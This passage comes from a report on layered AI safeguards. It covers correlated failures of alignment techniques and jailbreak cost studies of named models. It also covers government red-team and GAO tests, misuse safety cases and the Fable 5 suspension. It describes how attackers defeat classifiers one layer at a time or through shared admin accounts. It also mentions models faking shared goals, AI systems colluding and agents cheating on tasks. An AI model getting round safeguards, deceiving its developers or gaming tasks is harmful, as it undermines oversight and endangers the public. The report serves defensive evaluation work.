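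Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A variant uses ratings from another AI system that follows written rules. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

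- The model's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, spoils the model's behaviour in general.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The two techniques that involve a second AI system could also fail if the systems colluded. A developer who used all three techniques would therefore have much less protection than three independent layers would give. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, with representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns inside a model. The only condition in their table that clearly threatens both is that good behaviour fails to carry over, but nobody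 knows yet whether debate works in practice.

Dung and Mai based these judgements on the literature, and they call their analysis exploratory. Their table and text sometimes disagree. For example, a technique called iterated amplification has no problems with deception or collusion in the table, but may be prone to both according to the text. A shared weakness may also defeat some techniques much more often than others. But some of the conditions, such as a sudden jump in ability, could affect all of a developer's techniques at the same time, much like the common cause in the beta-factor model. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they think are promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques they analysed.

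### When an adversary chooses the input

The calculations so far average over ordinary inputs, but an attacker chooses which inputs to send. In the example with three classifiers, one harmful request in 400 gets past all of them when requests arrive at random. Someone who sends only hard requests gets through one time in eight. If a particular request gets past all three every time, the attacker only has to find that request. Layers that seem nearly independent in an operator's records can still share a weakness that ordinary requests rarely expose.

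Telling an attacker which layer blocked a request can also undo most of the benefit of combining layers. Suppose one attempt in 100 gets past any given layer, and the three layers react to unrelated features of a request. An attacker who learns only that he failed will need about a million attempts on average. If he can see which layer blocked him, and can change the feature it reacted to without affecting how the other layers respond, he will need about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in all.

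An operator can give the same refusal whichever layer blocked an attempt, so that the refusal doesn't reveal which layer it was. It is even better if the attacker can't get past the layers one at a time. That is more likely when the layers check different things, such as the request, the answer and the account's history, because a change that gets past one layer may trigger another.

An attacker may also attack something that all the layers depend on. If one administrator's account can switch off the classifiers, the permission checks and the logs, an attacker who steals its password can disable all three at once. OpenAI's rule that no single compromised service should open a way to the internet is aimed at this sort of weakness.

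### Can extra protection reduce security?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which he called common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

Added protection can itself cause a common-mode error. If one guard in 1,000 would help thieves, a force of five has a 0.5% chance of including one, and a force of 50 has a chance of nearly 5%. The added risk matters if a single insider can defeat the other guards. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. An AI company creates a similar problem if it adds a monitoring service that can read every conversation and control every agent, because an attacker could take over that service.

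Shirking happens when people relax because they expect somebody else to catch a problem. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of dangerous changes, and reviewers' errors are independent. Two equally careful reviewers would together miss 1%. But if each relies on the other and misses 40%, they would together miss 16%, which is worse than one careful reviewer.

Overcompensation means taking more risk because of extra protection. The joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, and some managers were reassured by the second when they saw damage to the first. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, both seals in one joint failed, and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board. An AI developer might similarly release a more dangerous model because it uses three classifiers instead of one.

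The usual reply to Sagan is that these arguments apply only to badly arranged layers. Adding a second classifier doesn't make the first less accurate, although the people who set the first one's threshold might become less careful. Separate teams can run the layers with separate credentials, and managers can judge each team on what its own layer misses. A new layer can also be allowed to block actions but not approve them, so an attacker who takes it over can cause an outage but can't use it to get an action approved.

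The mathematics supports using different kinds of layer. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and showed that diverse development methods make simultaneous failures less likely. If θ_A and θ_B measure how hard each input is for two kinds of safeguard, the chance that both fail is

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

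The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both layers, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the layers fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. There is little reason to expect a classifier that reads an agent's commands to fail on the same occasions as a database that keeps deleted records for seven days. There is more reason to expect two classifiers to fail together, even if they were trained on different data.

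Small differences between layers probably won't keep them from failing together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in the software development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures.

Even imperfect diversity can help. Ron and colleagues formed every possible team of three from their 48 programs and let each team vote. On average, the teams failed on 131 of the million inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The worst teams still failed 419 times, presumably because two of their members had the same error.

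### Measuring dependence

An operator can measure how far two layers depend on each other by running both on the same harmful requests and recording what each one misses. Ordinary logs often lack this data because a request that the first layer blocks never reaches the second.

Suppose two classifiers each miss 100 out of 10,000 harmful test requests. If their errors were independent, about one request would get past both. If 30 get past both, the second classifier misses 30% of what gets past the first, and the pair misses 0.3% of harmful requests instead of 0.01%.

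Researchers often express this as error consistency, which Goel and colleagues use as the starting point for their own measure:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two layers agree on a request when both are right or both are wrong. In this example they agree on 98.6% of requests, and independent layers with the same accuracy would agree on 98.02%, so k is about 0.29. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always fail together. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident the model is. For a safeguard that only blocks or allows, the 30% is probably more useful, because it can be used directly to calculate the combined failure rate.

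How often layers fail together in a test depends on which requests the operator tries. Red-teamers can measure how closely the layers' failures are linked under attack by trying to defeat each layer alone and then the whole system, and comparing how long each takes. If defeating a three-layer system takes no longer than defeating its strongest layer, the layers probably share a weakness.

Operators can also look for common causes directly. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers search for common failure modes and change the design, rather than trusting separate development to remove shared faults. For AI safeguards, that could mean listing every base model, data source, supplier, server and administrator account that more than one layer relies on. Testers can then disable or corrupt each one in a sealed copy of the system and count how many layers stop working.

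Strong dependence between layers is much easier to detect than weak dependence is to rule out. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high. This is because, by the rule of three, testers need to see a third layer catch about 300 harmful requests that got past the first two, without a miss, to support a claim that it misses at most 1% of them. If the first two layers each miss 1% independently, finding those 300 would take about 3 million harmful test requests. A test of 10,000 requests with no joint failures would support only a claim that the joint failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the one in a million expected if all three layers each missed 1% independently.

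## What tests of layered AI safeguards have found

Outsiders can rarely measure how often the layers of a commercial AI system fail together, because they can't send harmful requests to each layer separately. Instead, they attack the whole system and record whether they get through, how long it takes or what it costs. The results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Repeating a forbidden question ten times tests protection against casual misuse. To test protection against a capable adversary, a team might spend a day adapting its attack.

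### Anthropic's trial and its successors

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers work from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In 2024 the company invited outsiders to find a universal jailbreak for a model protected by a prototype. Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported that in thousands of hours of attempts, nobody found one that worked on all the test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic put a less strict version online for anyone to attack, and within days one participant found a universal jailbreak.

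Participants could study each refusal and try something else, so the test involved fairly capable adversaries, though it covered only questions about weapons. The test still matters because Anthropic promises to keep its current classifiers at least as robust as the first version.

Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with several layers of safeguards that July. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which also monitors the model's internal signals. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues suggest that such monitors can be harder to bypass than filters that read only text. They attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences.

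### The price of breaking four models

In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, ran the same attacks against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They started with 67 jailbreaking techniques, adapted mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

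The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and half made their harmful purpose plain. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

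Of the random combinations, 63 (6%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 (2%) were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's combinations, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 (46%) were for Gemini. Someone who knows which techniques tend to work therefore needs to try very few combinations to find a universal jailbreak for either model. Neither set contained one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

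FAR.AI also put each request to each model ten times without any jailbreak, as a persistent user might. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. Gemini matched GPT-5.6 Sol on this measure of casual misuse but was far weaker under attack, a difference that a developer testing only plain requests would have missed.

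FAR.AI's average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each average is the amount spent testing the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies total spending of roughly $3,650 and $5,000. They apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

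An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be minor variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly a product of three numbers:

expected cost ≈ price per query × candidates tried before one works × queries per candidate

In the middle number, near-copies count as partly the same jailbreak. The imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. He then tests the rest on about 100 requests, enough to be fairly confident that a candidate meets the 75% standard. Outside biology, this attacker would spend $102 to $206 per domain on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the eight-request check, he would spend several times as much. Changing the assumptions changed the amounts but not the order of the models.

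In the technical report for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 counted towards the $58 average cost if it was universal in just one domain, and none was universal in biology. The report therefore doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain we tested".

Timm and colleagues also recorded how many plain requests each company's system blocked before the model began to answer. The table shows these block rates, averaged over the two kinds of request, alongside the second cost estimate.

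| Kind of request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% blocked; $102 | 1% blocked; $307 | 1% blocked; none found | 100% blocked; none found |
| Biological | 82% blocked; none found | 99% blocked; none found | 90% blocked; none found | 100% blocked; none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% blocked; $136 | 0% blocked; $393 | 11% blocked; none found | 100% blocked; none found |
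| Explosives | 0% blocked; $164 | 0% blocked; $316 | 8% blocked; none found | 100% blocked; none found |
| Cyber | 0% blocked; $206 | 0% blocked; $581 | 88% blocked; none found | 100% blocked; none found |

Random search found no universal jailbreak wherever this first layer blocked more than 80% of plain requests. That suggests the first layer helps a lot, although it may block far fewer requests once an attacker has disguised them. A strong first layer isn't always needed, because GPT-5.6 Sol resisted most attacks in chemistry and explosives even though its first layer blocked almost nothing there. Its refusal training or later layers must have stopped those attacks.

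Safeguards can also improve in one domain but not in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

### What finding nothing proves

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations means, by the rule of three, that up to about 3 in 1,000 could still work. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 333 combinations on average to find one. FAR.AI is 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists, would cost at least about $14,200. But up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still work, so the result is far from showing that none do.

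The $14,200 figure is the same for every model and domain where random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. It reflects how much searching FAR.AI did, so it isn't evidence of whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Grading errors probably made the weaker models look better than they are. FAR.AI had people check 600 responses, mostly from earlier versions of the models, and found that its automated graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If the graders missed the same share everywhere, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to be recorded as working on 75%. The same error could hide a universal jailbreak for one of the stronger models, but the human checkers found no successful jailbreaks among 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models.

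The most important limit is that FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them on so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. Since adapting is part of what makes an adversary capable, the comparison mainly covers people who use published methods, whatever their experience. Failing the tests clearly shows that a model is weak, but a patient attacker may still get past a model that passes. The tests also covered only chat, so they provide no evidence about accidents with agents or about prompt injection. FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

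FAR.AI also has a possible conflict of interest. It says its recommendations draw on its work red-teaming frontier models, but neither the report nor the launch post names the developers it has worked for. A developer that has already seen FAR.AI's attacks may have fixed the weaknesses they exposed, and its models would then do better in this comparison than against an attacker whose methods it hadn't seen.

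### A minimum standard

FAR.AI also used these techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, developers should have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against the techniques and their combinations. No version that is already known or easy to find should reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI recommends several layers for this:

- monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals;
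- separate filters on inputs and outputs;
- training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's.

It also recommends testing techniques in combination, since they often work better together.

The standard sets a low design basis, but it is more specific than most of what developers publish. Their frameworks call for "sufficient" or "robust" safeguards, while FAR.AI lists kinds of attack that the safeguards must withstand. A developer that fails will struggle to argue that the standard is unrealistic, because other companies already meet it with defences they have described publicly. Passing doesn't guarantee security, and FAR.AI plans to add adaptive attacks in later versions.

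Version 1.0 has no limit on false positives, so a model that refused every request would pass. Claude Fable 5 did best on FAR.AI's plain requests, but its wide safety margin also drew complaints from honest users, and the comparison can't show how much its result depends on that margin. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a newer index that addresses this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar harmless requests it answers.

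### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute has a red team that can adapt its attacks, and it reports how long those attacks take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 for some kinds of request. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the red team needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and several hours for the later one. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

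In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. The similarity to the earlier figure of "several hours" doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the two figures may concern different kinds of request and the red team's methods have probably improved.

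Both figures describe requests that companies have worked hard to block. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the red team said that less protected kinds of request took about ten minutes. He also said the time varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A single figure for how long it takes to break a model can therefore mislead readers who don't know what kind of request it describes.

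These results are compatible with FAR.AI's failure to break the strongest models. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, but FAR.AI left that method out because it is adaptive. An adaptive attack may also cost less than FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 suggests. At $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of that. The comparison is rough, because the hacking tips may not have met FAR.AI's standard for a universal jailbreak, and the $1,200 leaves out the years it takes to become that skilled.

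Of the tests discussed here, the institute's are the closest to an attack by a capable adversary, but a few hours is a short time for such an adversary. Even RAND's weakest class of thief, a lone amateur, can spend days on an attempt, although they would lack the red team's skill and tools.

### Investigators posing as ordinary users

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok once each without telling the companies. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. GAO published the results in November but did not reveal which chatbot gave which answers.

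*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prepared prompts from published research and official bodies, which failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, using what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" and no specialist method. They had planned to give up on a chatbot after 24 working hours, but each one provided usable information in less than 12.

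GAO consulted a bomb squad commander and an electricity industry expert, and judged the chatbot-assisted plans largely viable. The plans did contain mistakes, including inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). For safety reasons, the investigators did not test every step.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and concluded that only three fell short of its current policy, yet GAO obtained information it considered viable for an attack. This could be because a safeguard that judges each answer separately can miss a plan that builds up over a conversation. The investigators' use of outside sources and their own experience may also have contributed. OpenAI argued that GAO did not consistently separate these from what ChatGPT had provided.

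Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots were more useful than a web search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but had not done one. Its tests therefore show that safeguards failed, but not how much more help the chatbots gave as a result than a web search would have.

Monitoring did little to stop the investigators. One company suspended an account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors.

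Four tests are too few to estimate how often such an attempt would succeed. Even if all four chatbots were equally easy to break, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 47%, at the 95% confidence level. GAO accepts that the results can't support a ranking. The models are also out of date. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra generally refused more often or gave safer answers when the company replayed the requests, but GAO did not verify this.

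The investigators posed as casual users, but they kept going after their prepared prompts failed, when a casual user would probably have given up. This suggests that the safeguards worked against casual users. They failed when the investigators continued for several hours and adapted to the chatbots' replies, which did not require unusual skill with AI.

### Failures with and without an attacker

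In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly tracks failures both with and without an attacker. Its reward hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks, with nobody attacking them, and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Other tests measure how often attackers get help with chemical or biological weapons, or hijack an agent through prompt injection.

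No attacker causes cheating and the user doesn't want it, but it isn't a simple accident either. Published results for three recent models cover cheating and both kinds of weapon.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Chemical safeguards broken in one attempt | Biological safeguards broken in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
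| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The three models rank in the same order in all three columns, but this is weak evidence that the two kinds of failure are correlated. Two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six. The chemical and biological results probably depend on much the same safeguards, so the second adds little independent evidence. Two of the three models also come from OpenAI.

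The published summaries highlight different models for prompt injection than for cheating, so the two sets of results can only be compared by company. According to iAfrica, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on cheating. On prompt injection, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon took the top two places, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. But a different Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs.

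The cheating and hijacking rankings agree more closely on the worst models. Models from Nvidia and Moonshot, whose weights anyone can download, were among the worst for cheating. Attackers also hijacked Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. But results can differ widely between models from the same company. Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a buyer would need both the cheating and hijacking results for the exact model.

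Gray Swan does private testing for AI developers and worked with Nvidia to create 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full control of the findings. The poor results for Nvidia's model are some reassurance that the findings are independent.

The percentages for cheating and for attacks also have different practical implications. If users give each model 1,000 tasks like those in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra should cheat about eight times and Gemini 4 Neon about 80. The tenfold difference remains however many tasks they give. But an attacker who keeps trying can narrow the difference between two safeguards. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have about a 76% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and about a 99.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. iAfrica reports that the tracker also found that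 these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

Gray Swan's public competitions show how much attackers differ in skill. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break about two dozen models. About one in four participants (1,179) succeeded, and they averaged about 133 breaks each. Attackers broke the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts.

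## How developers argue that safeguards suffice, and how a breach is judged

To show that a model is safe enough to release, a developer needs both test results, such as the 0.3% break rate for GPT-6.1 Terra, and an argument that attackers facing safeguards of that strength would do acceptably little harm. A written argument of this kind is called a safety case. In it, the developer makes a claim about how safe a system is in a stated use, supports the claim with evidence such as test results and operating records, and explains why the evidence is enough. Developers usually divide the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check.

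For accidents, much of the evidence can come from ordinary operation. Suppose the retailer claims that its database agent, with a separate copy to work on and delayed deletion, will permanently lose live data at most once in ten years. The retailer can't confirm this by waiting, but it can separately measure the rates behind the earlier estimate of one loss in about 14 years. Within months, it can learn from its logs how many tasks the agent handles, how often the agent makes a mistake and how many tasks change the live database. It can measure how many wrong deletions staff miss by running a drill in which somebody deletes test records. The retailer also needs a fault analysis, in which engineers check each part of the system for ways it could fail or be bypassed. Such an analysis might have caught the route around Railway's 48-hour delay.

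Operating logs are less useful as evidence about a capable adversary, who may not have attacked yet. The developer needs to know how long skilled testers took to get past the safeguards, what they knew and could spend, and how quickly its own staff notice and repair a breach. This evidence goes out of date as attackers learn, so the developer has to keep collecting it. For unauthorised use, a list of what each account can access is good evidence, as are tests in which ordinary employees try obvious ways to exceed their permissions.

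### A safety case for misuse

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through the case of an adversary in detail in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Several of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They imagine a developer whose chatbot could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

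The developer's main claim is that the chatbot doesn't raise expected harm above some threshold, such as a number of deaths a year. Three smaller claims support it:

- The chatbot can add that much risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- While the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own policies, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the chatbot is on offer.

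Most of the work goes into the claim about the known route. It proceeds in six steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. They keep it from the team that builds the safeguards.
2. A red team tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many hours each tester needs for how many answers, and grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards).
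3. The developer adds the time cost of safeguards that it tests separately. For example, testers who would have lost their accounts keep them, but the developer adds the hours that a different team needed to get a new account past the identity checks.
4. Experts estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work.
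5. An "uplift model" combines these estimates with the red team's hours to give the harm that the chatbot adds.
6. After release, the red team keeps searching. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer repairs the safeguards within a month or restricts access.

The red team has to be at least as good at getting round safeguards as the novices it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues would hire testers for this skill, pay them large sums for succeeding, and make sure they own no shares in the developer. Testers may make the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest, but a real novice following a plan could not. These choices are meant to make the estimated risk too high rather than too low.

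The uplift model has a short formula at its centre:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. The function f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The integral is the average chance of success across all novices. The developer calculates R without the chatbot and again with the safeguarded chatbot, and the difference is the uplift.

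The formula represents safeguards as a delay. For example, a novice might reach a 5% chance of success after 100 hours with an unguarded chatbot. If bypassing the safeguards to get the same answers takes another 200 hours, reaching 5% takes 300 hours, and many novices will have given up by then.

The formula doesn't include the speed of repair, so Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly removed all protection and counted successful attempts over the following months. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to use the help. A developer that always repairs within one month, an arbitrary limit, would have been fast enough.

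### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model to show how its inputs interact. Suppose an attack takes 12 months of work without AI, four months with an unguarded AI model and ten months with a guarded one, so the safeguards add six months. Each year 100 people begin an attempt. Half of those still trying give up each month, and 10% of those who finish the work succeed. One universal jailbreak becomes available during each attempt, and the developer takes a month to fix it.

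In the month when the jailbreak works, an attacker completes a quarter of the job. The other three quarters take seven and a half months at the pace the safeguards allow, so the whole job takes eight and a half months. About one person in 362 persists that long. The expected number of successes is 100 × 1/362 × 10%, or about 0.028 a year. Without any AI, one person in 4,096 would last the full 12 months, giving about 0.002 successes a year. The uplift is therefore about 0.025 a year, or one extra successful attack every 40 years. With no safeguards at all, there would be one extra successful attack about every 19 months.

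If each success killed 1,000 people, the uplift would be 25 expected deaths a year. A developer with a threshold of ten could not release the model. Halving the repair time would reduce the figure to 14, which is still too high, but doubling the delay would reduce it to about seven.

The next table shows what happens when one input gets twice as bad or twice as good and the others stay the same.

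| Input | Starting value | Extra attacks if it is twice as bad | Extra attacks if it is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who begin an attempt | 100 a year | One every 20 years | One every 79 years |
| Chance of success after finishing the work | 10% | One every 20 years | One every 79 years |
| Time to repair a jailbreak | 1 month | One every 13 years | One every 72 years |
| Delay from safeguards | 6 months | One every 8 years | One every 137 years |

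The estimated uplift depends most on how long the safeguards delay attackers. Doubling the number of attackers doubles the uplift, but each added month of work halves the number who finish. A delay longer than 12 months would gain the developer nothing, because at 12 months the guarded model is already slower than using no model, and attackers would use it only while the jailbreak works.

This result depends on how quickly people give up. If 30% of those still trying gave up each month, instead of half, there would be an extra attack about every three years instead of every 40. This change has a larger effect than doubling any input in the table, and the developer cannot control attackers' persistence or easily measure it.

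### Are the inputs only guesses?

Nobody keeps records of how many people begin planning a mass-casualty attack each year or when they give up. A critic can fairly say that the uplift model turns guesses into a figure that looks like a measurement, and that a developer eager to release could choose convenient guesses. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They list six assumptions behind it and say that some are false, though developers can adjust for them by overestimating risk. One assumption is that attempts are independent, but a jailbreak posted online would help many attackers in the same week. A developer that overestimates risk at every step may also hold back a model that is safe enough.

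A developer that releases a model without such a calculation is still assuming that few enough people will try, persist and succeed. If the assumptions are written down, others can see where they disagree. If one expert expects 100 attempts a year and another expects 1,000, their answers will differ tenfold. If they agree on the number of attempts but differ over whether 30% or 50% of attackers give up each month, their answers will differ nearly fourteenfold, and they will know to investigate the dropout rate next.

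This is a good reason to use the model to compare safeguards and organise a dispute, but a weaker reason to trust any single number it produces. A developer could publish the range of results that its experts consider plausible. If the threshold falls inside that range, the results are not enough to decide whether to release.

The approach also suits only slow attacks. Clymer and colleagues warn that a month is too long to wait for a repair if a user could do great harm within days or with a few requests. They leave fast attacks as an open problem. Developers have other options, according to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. They can argue that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without safeguards, or try to make society better able to withstand misuse, for example by hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

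### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over a breach of AI safeguards in cybersecurity, where attacks can be fast. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

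The order was an export control from the Department of Commerce. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the matter with officials and raised wider concerns about the most capable models.

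The government's worry is understandable, because Anthropic had itself described the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If the safeguards had a hole, anyone with an account might get some of that ability, and officials could not know at first how large the hole was. Little is public about the officials' reasoning, however, and most of it comes from Anthropic. web-9ja's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Just Got Killed by Export Controls*, a blog post, relays a news report that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had "refused" to fix the jailbreak beforehand. Anthropic mentions no refusal in its timeline, and a second-hand report is not enough to establish whether there was one.

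In a statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), Anthropic called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration for the one exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only reached into the classifiers' safety margin.

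The comparison is good evidence that these findings gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a prompt that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones. To rule that out, testers would have to try the prompt on software whose flaws weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

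Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak. Its safeguards were meant to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and its monitoring was meant to catch the rest. It had begun keeping customer data for 30 days to support that monitoring. The company said that if governments withdrew models over findings like this one, new releases from leading developers would essentially stop. Similarly, under a safety case of the kind Clymer and colleagues describe, a developer recalculates the risk after a breach and has a fixed time to repair the safeguard, but it may keep the model running if the risk stays below the threshold. Anthropic had not published such a threshold or calculation for Fable 5, so officials could not check the Amazon report against one.

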